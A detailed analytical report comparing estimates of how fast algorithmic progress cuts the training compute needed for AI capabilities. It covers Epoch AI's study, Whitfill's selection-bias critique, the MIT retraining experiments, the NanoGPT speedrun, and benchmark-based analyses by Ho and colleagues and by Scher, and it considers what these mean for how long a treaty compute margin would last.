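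Epoch AI's newsletter essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a third interval. It puts the study's rate at 3 times a year, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 64, or 0.6 to 5.7 years per tenfold gain. This is almost certainly the NeurIPS interval converted from halving times to yearly gains. Halving every 2 months is a 64-fold gain a year, and halving every 22 months is a 1.46-fold gain, which rounds to 1.5. That rounding is why the slow end is 5.7 years instead of 6.1. The confidence level is probably 90 per cent, as in the abstract, rather than 95, because the pooled 95 per cent interval in the table is wider.

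The economist Parker Whitfill found an error in the study's code. Correcting it changed the numbers little, and the essay attributes the wider interval to the updated data.

The first version's pooled estimate already reached down to 0.4 years, so the drop in the fast end between the two abstracts, from 1.4 years to about half a year, is not a sign of new evidence. The researchers are sceptical of the fastest halving times and say that they include them for transparency. It would be wrong for a drafter to ignore them for that reason alone, since the same noisy data produced the slow end.

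### Whitfill's objection

The formula assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time, which the newsletter essay acknowledges is wrong. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, examines how this assumption biases the estimate if a laboratory's methods also affect how much compute it uses.

If laboratories with better methods also train larger models on more data, their models do well for both reasons. The dataset records only model size and the amount of training data, so the fit would attribute all of the improvement to those, and the exponent β would come out too high. Because training datasets also grow over the years, the fit would attribute too little of the improvement to the passage of time, and b would come out too low. Both errors would lower the estimated rate of progress, which depends on b/β. True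 progress would then be faster than the estimate, and a compute margin would run out sooner.

If the laboratories with better methods use less data, the bias reverses. Extra data then appears to help very little, the estimated rate is too fast, and the margin lasts longer than 2.2 years. Whitfill proves both results for a simplified case in which only the amount of data limits performance. He doesn't know which direction of bias applies in practice. Firms with the largest datasets may also have the best algorithms, but a firm whose methods already give it the leading model has little reason to pay for more data.

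To see how large the bias could be, Whitfill ran simulations with the dataset sizes and dates from Epoch's study. He set the true rate of progress in data efficiency at 45 per cent a year, compounded continuously, about half of what Epoch found. With a correlation of 0.5 between the quality of a laboratory's methods and the logarithm of its dataset size, the fit returned 16.5 per cent. With a correlation of −0.5, it returned 93 per cent. A tenfold gain in data efficiency takes 5.1 years at the true rate, but the estimate would be 14 years in the first case and 2.5 in the second. Whitfill warns against taking the exact sizes of these biases seriously, because they depend on how much he assumed methods vary between laboratories.

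Whitfill also offers a hint about the direction of the bias. Experiments that hold the methods fixed, which avoids this bias, give a β of about 0.37, while Epoch's fit gives about 0.04. The second case predicts an exponent that is too low. Dividing by 0.37 instead of 0.04 makes the estimated progress about nine times slower. If the same correction applied to the whole rate, a tenfold margin would last about 20 years, and the 22,000-fold total would shrink to threefold. He calls this a first-pass argument and says the two exponents could differ for many other reasons.

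Epoch AI had already suggested one in the first version of its study. Most of its models lie in a range of compute where scaling laws with very different exponents have similar slopes, so it is hard to tell from the data which exponent is right. Its fit also implies that loss falls with roughly the twentieth root of compute, close to the scaling law that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020. A small exponent therefore needn't be a sign of selection bias. The full ninefold correction is also hard to reconcile with the cruder check, which doesn't use β. The correction implies a halving time of six years, while the check gave about 12 to 17 months in the NeurIPS version. That gap is large, although the check also relies on published models and so could be affected by selection too.

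In Epoch AI's newsletter essay, a co-author of the study called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". He still thinks that efficiency improves severalfold each year, because different estimation methods all suggest rapid progress. He also cites gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released in 2025. It does much better than GPT-3, from 2020, on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, although both took the same amount of training compute. He estimates from this that efficiency improves by a factor of 2 to 5 each year, so a tenfold gain would take 1.4 to 3.3 years.

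The agreement between methods is weaker support than it seems, because Whitfill's objection applies to almost any estimate based on published models. The GPT comparison is more convincing because both models come from one company, which removes differences between laboratories, but it is a single case. The objection widens the range around 2.2 years without giving a better central figure. Whitfill suggests either running experiments that assign methods or compute at random, or using published data from cases where a laboratory's compute use changed for reasons unrelated to the quality of its methods.

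### Gains outside the estimate

The eight-month halving time covers only pre-training. Epoch AI deliberately left out later improvements, such as better fine-tuning, prompts that get a model to reason step by step, and search over possible answers, which can make a pre-trained model much better at tasks such as programming or mathematics. If those abilities are the dangerous ones, the compute needed to reach them falls faster than the compute needed to predict Wikipedia text, and a tenfold margin lasts less than 2.2 years.

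The data also stop in 2023, and work since 2025 finds faster rates for later models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a median of 16 times a year. At that rate, a tenfold compute margin lasts ten months.

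## Retraining old and new architectures at small scale

Researchers can avoid the selection bias that Whitfill describes by retraining old and new designs themselves. Gundlach and colleagues at MIT did this in 2025 with language-model designs from 2012 to 2023, and found that the compute a newer design saves depends on the size of the training run. At the small scale where they trained their models, the results imply that a tenfold saving took about ten years. Their extrapolation to the typical notable model of 2023 implies 2.9 years.

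### Sixfold at one scale, 26-fold at another

The oldest design they trained was the LSTM, a network that processes text one token at a time and was the usual choice before the transformer. They compared it with a modern transformer and a "retro" transformer, which used older versions of the activation function, normalisation, encoding of word order and learning-rate schedule.

The team trained all three designs on the same collection of web text, 128 tokens at a time, using eight V100 chips. The transformers ranged from 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs from 1.6 to 11 million. For each design, the team recorded the lowest loss that any size reached at each amount of compute.

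To reach a loss of 5.3, which takes a transformer about 10^15 FLOP, the LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute as the modern transformer. To reach a loss of 4.4, it needed 26 times as much. Epoch AI's newsletter essay places this second comparison at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Compute rose 30-fold between the two points and the gain rose 4.1-fold. The study doesn't turn the points into a rule, but the arithmetic is simple:

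log(26 / 6.3) / log(30) = 0.42

The gain grows roughly as the 0.4 power of compute, so ten times the compute makes the gain about 2.5 times larger. A power law can fit any two points, so this is only a rough summary of the range between them.

The two transformers, by contrast, had almost parallel scaling curves. At the small end, the LSTM needed 4.7 times as much compute as the retro transformer and 6.3 times as much as the modern one, so all four newer components together made the transformer only about 1.3 times as efficient.

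The team also tested improvements one at a time. Newer normalisation and Adam, the usual optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training), each gave a gain of about twofold, and most other changes gave less. The gains also overlap. In a revised version of the paper, the separate gains multiply to a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, but the complete package gave a 7.9-fold improvement. Multiplying the published gains of individual techniques would overstate algorithmic progress and so underestimate how many years of it a compute margin equals.

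A group at the University of Chicago found a similar pattern. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes the group's tests on a reduced GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters. Layer normalisation, rotary embeddings (a way of encoding word order) and FlashAttention together gave a 3.5-fold gain. The saving in FLOP may be smaller, because FlashAttention shortens training without changing the number of operations. The group used the literature to estimate a 10- to 50-fold gain from the transformer itself at large scale.

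### Extending the curves to 2023 and 2025

Gundlach and colleagues found a second scale-dependent gain, which comes from how developers divide compute between model size and data. Kaplan and colleagues recommended in 2020 putting most extra compute into larger models. With 100 times the compute, their rule gives about 29 times the parameters but only 3.5 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that both should grow about equally, or roughly tenfold each in this example. Researchers call this Chinchilla scaling, after Hoffmann's model.

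The MIT team calculated the gain from Hoffmann's published formula instead of training models. The gain is 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the team's 2023 value on the trend line of notable models. The calculation assumes that developers followed Kaplan's rule before they switched. For many models, nobody outside the laboratory knows which rule the developers used, so theaggregate figure may overstate the gain if some never followed Kaplan's.

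To estimate total progress, the team extended its fitted curves to the same 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The change from LSTMs to transformers contributes a 725-fold gain, Chinchilla scaling 3.7-fold and scale-independent improvements 2.6-fold, which multiply to about 6,930-fold. That is about a third of the 22,000-fold estimate from published models. Over the 11 years from 2012 to 2023, it averages 2.23-fold a year, or a tenfold gain every 2.9 years.

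Progress that does not depend on scale is much slower. A 2.6-fold gain over 11 years is 9 per cent a year, and at that rate a tenfold gain would take between 26 and 27 years. Most of the 2.6-fold gain is attributed to mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, and the team took its estimate of a twofold gain for them from the literature. The four newer components account for the remaining 1.3-fold gain.

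People also quote a total of over 20,000-fold from this work. That figure and the 6,930 both come from the paper's first version, but they apply to different amounts of compute. The larger total, 21,400-fold, is for 2025, when the compute trend line, growing 4.2-fold a year, reaches about 2 × 10^23 FLOP. Transformers have a larger advantage at that scale, but the total also covers two more years, so the annual rate is nearly the same. Epoch AI's essay gives the 2.23-fold rate for runs of about 10^23 FLOP, but the team calculated it from the 2023 total.

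In the revised paper, the team trained somewhat larger LSTMs and reduced the 2023 total to 3,360-fold. The table converts each total, counting from 2012. The first row is the measured 6.3-fold gain, doubled to account for mixture-of-experts so that it covers the same improvements as the other rows.

| Scale and version | Total gain | Years counted | Years per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 FLOP, first version | 12.6× | 11 | 10.0 |
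| 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, first version | 6,930× | 11 | 2.9 |
| 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, revised version | 3,360× | 11 | 3.1 |
| About 2 × 10^23 FLOP, first version | 21,400× | 13 | 3.0 |
| Scale-independent gains only | 2.6× | 11 | 26.5 |

These totals exclude gains from better datasets and tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens. The team estimated from the literature that datasets contributed about a threefold gain and tokenisers about 1.6-fold. Including both would raise the small-scale total to about 60-fold and shorten the time for a tenfold gain from ten years to 6.2.

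### Why one figure in years isn't enough

A single rate describes progress at every scale only if better methods shift the scaling curve without making it steeper. The transformer's curve is steeper than the LSTM's, so the same 11 years of research cut the compute needed tenfold about every ten years at 10^15 FLOP and every three years at 10^22 FLOP. Each figure is useful only near its own scale.

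With steeper curves, the rate also depends on the old method chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last but with no new ideas. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by 63 per cent a year, or tenfold in 4.7 years, while their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at twofold. Algorithmic progress could therefore appear rapid for years without anyone inventing anything, because the training runs were growing.

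A compute margin set now starts from today's transformers. Most of the measured gain came from replacing the LSTM with the transformer, a one-time change. The 2.9 years therefore describe how fast the compute requirement fell in the past, and would apply to a margin set now only if researchers keep finding changes as important as the transformer.

### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The 2.9 years also depend on extrapolating far beyond the range of the experiments. In its essay, Epoch AI points out that the team trained models with 10^13 to 10^18 FLOP, and LSTMs with less than 10^17, then drew conclusions about runs of 10^23, which is five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments for transformers and six for LSTMs. Epoch AI adds that the scale dependence may change with scale, so the gap could stop widening somewhere between the experiments and the frontier.

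The total is very sensitive to the slope. Between 3 × 10^16 and 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, changing the slope from 0.42 to 0.32 or 0.52 divides or multiplies the total by almost four. The years are less sensitive because they depend on the logarithm of the total. With a starting total of 6,930-fold, those changes would give 3.4 or 2.5 years per tenfold gain. If the gap stopped widening at 10^18 FLOP, the total would stay at about 220-fold and a tenfold gain would take 4.7 years. Even a badly wrong extrapolation could therefore leave the answer below the ten years measured at 10^15 FLOP.

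The fitted curves have some support. An independent study that used the same tokeniser and similar data found a similar slope for transformers, and earlier work on speech also found steeper scaling for transformers than for LSTMs. The LSTM curve is more doubtful, because the MIT team found very little literature on scaling LSTMs and acknowledges that more thorough tuning might improve the LSTM slope. Several earlier studies found that changing the architecture had little effect on the slope.

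The Chicago group estimated that moving from LSTMs to transformers gave a 20- to 50-fold gain at around 10^19 FLOP. The MIT team's revised extrapolation to 2017 compute levels gives 77-fold, and a line through the two points in its first version gives more than 200-fold at 10^19 FLOP. If the Chicago estimate is right, the MIT team's curves for the two architectures already diverge too fast well below frontier compute.

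Scale dependence can't explain all recent progress either. In its essay, Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and suggests that better data is the more likely reason. The retraining experiments held the data fixed, so they would not measure any gains from better data.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

A public contest offers another controlled comparison, with larger models and much newer methods. In the NanoGPT speedrun, participants train a language model to a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a collection of web text, as fast as they can on eight H100 chips. The target comes from a 2024 reproduction of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) lists the early records and the rules. Participants may change almost anything except the stream of training and test data, and must submit enough runs to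 show that their average loss meets the target.

The reproduction trained on 10 billion tokens, which takes about 7 × 10^18 FLOP. That is far more compute than the MIT experiments used, but less than 1/100,000 of 10^24 FLOP.

| Date | Time in minutes | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2024 | 45 | The GPT-2 reproduction |
| 6 June 2024 | 31.4 | Tuned learning rate, rotary embeddings |
| 4 October 2024 | 24.9 | Muon, a new optimiser |
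| 14 October 2024 | 15.2 | New activation function, normalisation and initial values |
| 19 November 2024 | 5.03 | FlexAttention, a faster way to compute attention, over longer text (7.2 before) |
| 16 January 2025 | 2.99 | Many small changes to attention and the optimiser |
| March 2026 | 1.43 | Dozens of further records |

METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, gives the March 2026 time and counted 77 records by 36 contributors. The overall speed-up is 31-fold in 22 months, or 1.2 years per tenfold, but progress was very uneven. The first eight months imply about seven months per tenfold. The record then stayed near three minutes until July 2025, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, and fell to two minutes and 20 seconds over the following three months. From February 2025 to March 2026 the rate was 3.4 years per tenfold. Wang (2026)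 reported a further record of 77.34 seconds in June, down from 79.7.

These records measure training time, but a compute margin depends on the number of operations. Some records came only from making the chips work faster. For example, a new version of PyTorch, the software library behind the training code, cut the time from 13.1 to 12 minutes. But by early 2025 the number of training tokens had also fallen, from 10 billion to 0.73 billion. If the model stayed about the same size, the operations fell about 14-fold while the time fell 15-fold, so most of the early speed-up came from using less compute.

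The fast start came mostly from adopting or adapting existing techniques. METR classified the records by where their ideas came from, with help from an AI coding assistant. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries contributed a 6.7-fold gain, adaptations of existing work 3.0-fold, and ideas invented in the contest only 1.6-fold. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records. If inventions alone continued at that 1.6-fold pace, a tenfold gain would take almost nine years.

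A longer period is more informative. METR cites two analyses of efficiency gains since OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019, and both estimate that the number of operations needed fell about 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year. At that rate, a tenfold gain takes 4.3 to 4.9 years. Seven years would bring a roughly 30-fold gain, about what the contest achieved in 22 months from a similar starting point.

Training costs give a similar estimate after adjusting for cheaper chips. Willison (2026) quotes a calculation that reaching GPT-2's level cost about $43,000 in 2019 and $73 in January 2026, a 600-fold fall. With price performance doubling every 2.1 years, as Heim and Koessler report, cheaper chips account for about a tenfold fall. The remaining 60-fold fall over seven years is equivalent to a tenfold fall every 3.9 years. This still includes gains from better use of the chips and better data, so better methods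 alone would have reduced the operations needed more slowly.

### Tuning to one target

Contestants only have to reach one loss on one dataset at one scale, and some of their gains won't hold if any of these changes. Jordan agrees that some of the methods are unlikely to scale, particularly those that impose extra structure on the network. One such method caps the model's raw scores for each possible next token, and lowering the cap from 30 to 15 set a record in January 2025.

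One early test suggests how much of the gain carries over to larger models. Jordan applied the version of 18 October 2024 to a model with 1.5 billion parameters, about 12 times as many as the small model. The larger model matched GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, at 2.5 times lower cost than the standard reproduction. On the small model, that day's records were 3.4 to 3.8 times faster than the baseline. The two comparisons use different measures, but the gain appears to have shrunk with scale, whereas the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew.

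Repeated attempts at the same target also produce improvements that may not help elsewhere. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two AI agents working on a version of the contest limited to the optimiser and a few settings. In two weeks they made about 10,000 training runs, using about 14,000 chip-hours, and cut the best result from 2,990 training steps to 2,930. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* lists a later best of 2,726, almost 9 per cent below the human record. A developer planning one very large run can't do thousands of trial runs at full size.

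The starting point probably inflates the gain too. The GPT-2 reproduction used about 80 tokens per parameter, four times what Hoffmann and colleagues recommend, so a somewhat larger model could probably have reached the same loss with less compute even in 2024. But contestants aren't allowed to improve the data, so the speedrun doesn't measure progress in data. Some of its methods have also proved useful outside the contest. By Jordan's estimate, a model trained with Muon learns about 1.5 times as much from each token as one trained with Adam, and METR notes that the developers of the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 adopted Muon.

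The speedrun and the retraining study differ sharply on improvements made since the transformer. The MIT team found only a 2.6-fold scale-independent gain up to 2023, while the speedrun achieved about a 30-fold gain over GPT-2. Their overall figures near 10^18 FLOP are close: the line through the study's two points gives 4.7 years per tenfold margin in compute, and the speedrun gives 4.3 to 4.9. But the study's figure comes mostly from replacing the LSTM, whereas the speedrun started with a transformer.

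The team chose a few well-known components and tested no optimiser newer than Adam, so it would have missed many of the small changes that the speedrun contestants combined. The figure of 26.5 years per tenfold is therefore probably far too long for scale-independent progress as a whole. The speedrun's four to five years are probably too short for gains that carry over to other models, but the single test at 1.5 billion parameters is not enough to estimate by how much.

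## Recent models compared on benchmark indexes

The eight-month halving time is based only on how well models published by 2023 predict text. Two analyses from December 2025 use benchmark scores instead and include models released as late as that autumn. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year, so a tenfold margin would last 1.3 years. Aaron Scher, whose analysis MIRI published, gets 16-fold or 57-fold a year depending on how he averages, so the same margin would last ten months or seven months.

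Benchmarks test skills such as writing code and answering scientific questions, which are closer than text prediction to what treaty drafters worry about. They also capture some of the gains from post-training, which the eight-month figure leaves out. Their drawback is that developers can aim for a good score.

### Thirty-eight benchmarks on one scale

No single benchmark stays useful long enough to measure years of progress. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score zero, although GPT-2 was much better. On WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reading, OpenAI's o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly full marks.

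Ho and colleagues therefore combined 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that each model has a single capability C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, and fitted

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped function running from 0 to 100 per cent. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. Two models can be compared even if they never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests they did take. The units are arbitrary, and the researchers fixed them by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

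One number can't describe a model completely. Claude models, for example, score higher than the fit predicts on a coding benchmark and lower on one that uses images. But the fit predicts most scores well on benchmarks that many models have been tested on.

The next step relates capability to training compute F:

C = k × ln(F) + b

Here k is the capability that extra compute buys and b is the quality of a model's methods and data. If b rises by Δb each year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k) a year. The years per tenfold are then

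t = 2.303 × k / Δb.

To measure k, the researchers needed models that differ in compute but not in methods. They had enough data for three such families, Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models in each. The average k is 0.168, which means that ten times the compute adds 0.39 units of capability. The researchers used this k to calculate b for the other models. Among the most capable models of the day, excluding distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 units a year. A tenfold increase in compute is therefore worth 1.3 years of better methods (0.39 / 0.297). Capability at the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, so on this estimate better methods account for slightly more than half of the rise.

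### How much depends on twelve Llama models

The years per tenfold are proportional to k, which varies a lot between the three families. The table also gives the results when the researchers follow the models with the best methods (the highest b) instead of the most capable ones. Brackets give 95 per cent intervals, except in the second row, where they give the range across families.

| Source of k | Models followed | Gain per year | Years per tenfold |
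|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the three families | Most capable | 6× | 1.3 |
| Average of the three families | Best methods | 9× (3 to 40) | 1.0 (0.6 to 2.1) |
| Llama | Most capable | 5× (2 to 10) | 1.4 (1.0 to 3.3) |
| Llama 2 | Most capable | 4× (1 to 10) | 1.7 (1.0 to about 9) |
| Llama 3.1 | Most capable | 20× (7 to 50) | 0.8 (0.6 to 1.2) |
| All models with known compute | Most capable | 2.7× (1.1 to 6.5) | 2.3 (1.2 to 24) |
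| All models with known compute | Best methods | 3.5× (2.6 to 4.8) | 1.8 (1.5 to 2.4) |
| Regression on compute and date | All | 20× (7 to 40) | 0.8 (0.6 to 1.2) |

The paper gives the overall range as 1 to 50 times a year. Epoch AI's newsletter essay, by the study's first author, gives it as 2 to 50 times a year, or 0.6 to 3.3 years per tenfold. The paper's lower figure of 1 is rounded; a rate of exactly 1 would mean no progress, so the margin would last forever. The low end for Llama 2, a rise of 0.05 units a year with k at 0.20, is about 1.3 times a year, or roughly nine years per tenfold.

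Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 result because they can't explain why extra compute helped that family so much less, but they have no strong reason to exclude it. Without it, the central estimate would be about 1.6 years.

Estimating k from all the models at once avoids relying on one company's twelve models, but it attributes some of the gains from better methods to compute, which makes progress look too slow. The regression in the last row includes the release date to correct for this. But compute and date rose together, so this kind of data is of little use for separating their effects, and adding the date raises the estimate from about 3 times a year to 20.

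The rows that follow the best methods are more relevant for a cap, because the cap will fail against those methods first. Using these rows shortens the margin on the family average from 1.3 years to about one.

Including distilled models adds a fourth family, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, but makes surprisingly little difference to the estimate, which is about 5 times a year. Distillation should speed up catch-up, but this method tracks the most capable models, few of which are distilled. The researchers also admit they often can't tell which models are distilled, since developers rarely say.

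### Checking against individual models

The researchers also estimated the rate directly from the data. In each band of capability 0.3 units wide, they found the first model, picked out the later models that used less compute than any before them, and fitted a line through these. In the ten bands they report, the compute required fell between 2- and 400-fold a year. The median was 10-fold, at which a tenfold compute margin equals one year of progress. The two fastest bands, at 300- and 400-fold, overlap and share many of the same models, so they are hardly independent evidence. The two most capable bands both give a twofold fall a year, at which a tenfold margin equals 3.3 years.

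A companion check holds compute fixed and measures how much capability rose. The median gain is 0.4 units a year, which, with k at 0.168, also comes to about one year of progress per tenfold increase in compute. Models trained with about 10^24 FLOP gained 0.3 units a year, or 1.3 years per tenfold. Those just below 10^25 gained 0.7 to 0.8, and those slightly above it gained only 0.2 to 0.4. The gains don't rise steadily with scale, but each figure comes from ten models or fewer. Ho and colleagues say they have too little data to test for scale dependence, and they assume there is none.

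They tested whether laboratories inflate their scores. They compared nine benchmarks on which at least one leading laboratory had reported results with ten on which none had, all from 2024 or later. Models came out 0.12 units more capable on the first set, but random splits of the benchmarks often produce a gap that large. With k at 0.168, a gap of 0.12 units corresponds to one doubling of compute, so even if it is real, it could not account for a sixfold gain every year. The test can't show whether benchmarks in general exaggerate progress on real work, because both sets consist of benchmarks. Epoch AI guesses in its essay that they do, though not by much.

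### A line for each score

Scher mainly used this direct method. He took training compute from Epoch AI's database and scores from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. At the time, the index was an average of ten benchmarks. For each score from 5 to 65, in steps of five, he listed the models that had reached it and kept those that used less compute than every earlier one. The slope of a line through these models gives the rate of catch-up progress at that score. At 65, only one model qualified, which is too few to fit a line.

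| Score reached | Record-setting models | Period | Fall per year | Years per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | March 2023 – August 2025 | 16× | 0.84 |
| 10 | 3 | March 2023 – April 2024 | 70× | 0.54 |
| 15 | 6 | March 2023 – July 2025 | 11× | 0.96 |
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 – July 2025 | 9× | 1.07 |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024 – July 2025 | 210× | 0.43 |
| 30 | 5 | December 2024 – September 2025 | 17× | 0.82 |
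| 35 | 5 | January – September 2025 | 26× | 0.71 |
| 40 | 6 | January – September 2025 | 17× | 0.82 |
| 45 | 6 | February – September 2025 | 30,000× | 0.22 |
| 50 | 2 | August – September 2025 | 2× | 3.1 |
| 55 | 2 | August – September 2025 | 11× | 0.95 |
| 60 | 2 | August – September 2025 | 6× | 1.3 |

The median of the twelve rates is 16 times a year, or 0.83 years per tenfold. Scher also averaged the logarithms of the rates, weighting each level by how much he trusted it and giving the top levels no weight. This gives 57 times a year, or 0.57 years per tenfold. In his title he rounds the rate to 60, the top of the range of 3 to 60 that Barnett cites.

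The median summarizes this table better than the average of 57 times a year, which depends heavily on the row with a score of 45. Without that row, and with the other weights unchanged, the average drops to 25 times a year. Without the row with a score of 25 as well, it drops to 17, almost the same as the median. Averaging the years instead of the rates, with all of Scher's weights, gives 0.72 years.

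The row for 45 starts with xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level and, by Epoch AI's estimate, used far less compute. Scher doesn't believe algorithms improved by an order of magnitude in that week. In a similar case from Epoch AI's essay, OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the compute. If a fivefold reduction each month were the trend, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year.

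The rows that show slow progress are no more reliable. At a score of 50, the line is fitted to only two models, five weeks apart, and its slope implies that their training compute differed by about 8 per cent. At 60, the two models were eight weeks apart and their compute differed by about 30 per cent. Estimates of training compute are rarely accurate enough to detect such small differences, so these rows provide almost no evidence about progress.

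Errors in the compute estimates also tend to exaggerate progress. The method looks for the model with the least compute, so an estimate that is much too low sets a record, while one that is much too high usually has no effect. As more models come out, the lowest estimate is likely to be further below the true figure, so the line would slope downwards even if methods didn't improve. Early versions of Scher's analysis gave rates such as 200 times a year because Epoch AI's database had wrong compute figures for a couple of models. He corrected the ones he found.

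The line starts at GPT-4 for every score from 5 to 20, but weaker models had probably passed 5 before it with much less compute. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for instance, scores 8.3 and is missing only because nobody has a compute estimate for it. Starting from GPT-4 makes the early fall in required compute look too steep, which is one reason Scher gave the lowest scores less weight.

Scher also repeated the analysis with different data. His main results use compute estimates that Epoch AI rates as confident or likely. With only the confident estimates, the weighted mean is 47 times a year and the median 13, with rates ranging from 1.15 at a score of 10 (16 years per tenfold) to 19,400 at a score of 45. With every estimate included, the weighted mean is 55 and the median 70, and Grok 4 raises the rates for scores of 50 and above to between a hundred million and more than 10^16 times a year. Because Artificial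 Analysis had estimated some older models' scores without testing them, Scher also ran the analysis using only data from July 2024 onward, which gave a median of about 17 and a weighted mean of about 71.

His own best guess is about 20 times a year, lower than 57, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200. That is 0.77 years per tenfold (0.43 to 3.3). He previously believed the figure of 3 times a year. He takes the slower fall in the price of running models as a small reason to prefer a lower rate.

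### Two pairs of models

As a check that doesn't require fitting a line, Scher directly compared Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct with Qwen3-30B-A3B, which Alibaba released seven and a half months later. The older model has 72 billion parameters and trained on 18 trillion tokens, which comes to 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP at six operations per parameter per token, plus a tenth for post-training. The newer model scores higher, though Scher estimates that it took 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, or 11 times less.

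An 11-fold saving in seven and a half months is about 47-fold a year, or 0.6 years for a tenfold saving. This understates the saving, since the newer model is also better. The pair fits Scher's faster figure of 57-fold a year, at which an 11-fold saving would take 7.1 months.

Some of the newer model's advantage comes from reasoning at length before it answers. It produced about 60 million tokens on the index's tests, against 8.5 million for the older model, and at Scher's preferred prices its run cost about $38, against $3.40. But the two base models were also close in ability before post-training, so most of the 11-fold reduction in compute probably came from pre-training. Some of the reduction may be due to training text written by larger models, which, like distillation, helps only with catch-up. Scher picked the pair partly because both models were near the frontier of compute efficiency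 at their release. The pair shows that his fast rate can occur, but a typical pair might well show slower progress.

In the comparison of GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, which gave 1.4 to 3.3 years per tenfold, the two models used about the same compute but scored differently. Epoch AI's essay uses the rise in MMLU scores with pre-training compute among OpenAI's non-reasoning models to estimate how much more compute the older methods would have needed to match the newer model. The estimated gain is 2 to 5 times a year, or roughly 30- to 3,000-fold over the five years between the two models.

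This estimate depends on the slope of the curve for the older models, just as the Rosetta Stone estimate depends on k. The Qwen comparison does not depend on a slope, but it covers less than eight months at one company. The GPT comparison also averages over five years, starting in 2020. If progress sped up after 2023, as the essay's author thinks possible, both estimates could be right. A cap set now should therefore allow for the faster rate.

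### Shah's objections

Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind and a co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, challenged Scher's result soon after it appeared. He suspected that it came mainly from two models, Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. People in the field widely believe that both developers used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. A line that starts from such a model falls steeply once a more efficient laboratory reaches the same score with less compute.

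Differences between laboratories are large enough to cause this. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* finds that developers differ by up to 61-fold in the compute they need for a given capability, which is as much as a year of progress at Scher's weighted mean. The same study attributes only a 7.5-fold gain over its sample period to methods that all developers share, while the compute needed to reach modest capability levels fell by up to 8,000-fold. Catching up with an inefficient model can therefore look fast even when the best methods improve much more slowly.

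Shah was wrong about Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, though. Scher had already recalculated every slope with one record-setting model left out at a time. Without Grok 3, the compute needed to score 45 still falls by 3.5 orders of magnitude a year. Llama 3.1-405B affects only the slope for a score of 25, and it isn't the most influential model there. Scher then ran the whole analysis without either model. The weighted mean fell from 57-fold to 44-fold a year, and the median stayed at 16-fold. At the weighted mean rate, a tenfold margin in training compute is therefore worth 0.61 years of progress instead of 0.57.

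Shah accepted this, and noticed that a very small model, EXAONE 4.0 with 1.2 billion parameters, was also important to the row for 25. He still thought the weighted mean had changed a lot for what was really one data point, so he preferred the median. His suggestion to report two rates, one for catching up with Grok or Llama and one for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini, is still good. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish too little about their training compute for anyone to estimate the second rate well. For example, OpenAI's o1 would have reached Grok 3's level first and plausibly with less compute, but Scher had no reliable figure for it.

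Shah also argued that the method is unreliable because its rates range from 1.15 to 19,400 times a year, or to more than 10^16 with Grok 4 included. Scher had criticised the Rosetta Stone paper for putting its own direct check in an appendix for lack of data, when its main analysis took k from only twelve models. Shah replied that the direct method's main problem is its sensitivity to choices that shouldn't matter. Scher agreed that nobody should trust the exact figure, but pointed out that even the low end of his results is mostly above 3 times a year. In the main table, only the score of 50 gives a lower rate.

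Shah also gave reasons to think the true rate is lower than Scher's estimate. Later models have been tuned more to the benchmarks, and more of the test questions have leaked into their training data. They are also more likely to have had reasoning training, which makes them use more compute when they answer. None of these factors affects the older estimates based on text prediction, which are too low because of what they leave out. Shah agreed that 3 times a year is too low for catch-up progress.

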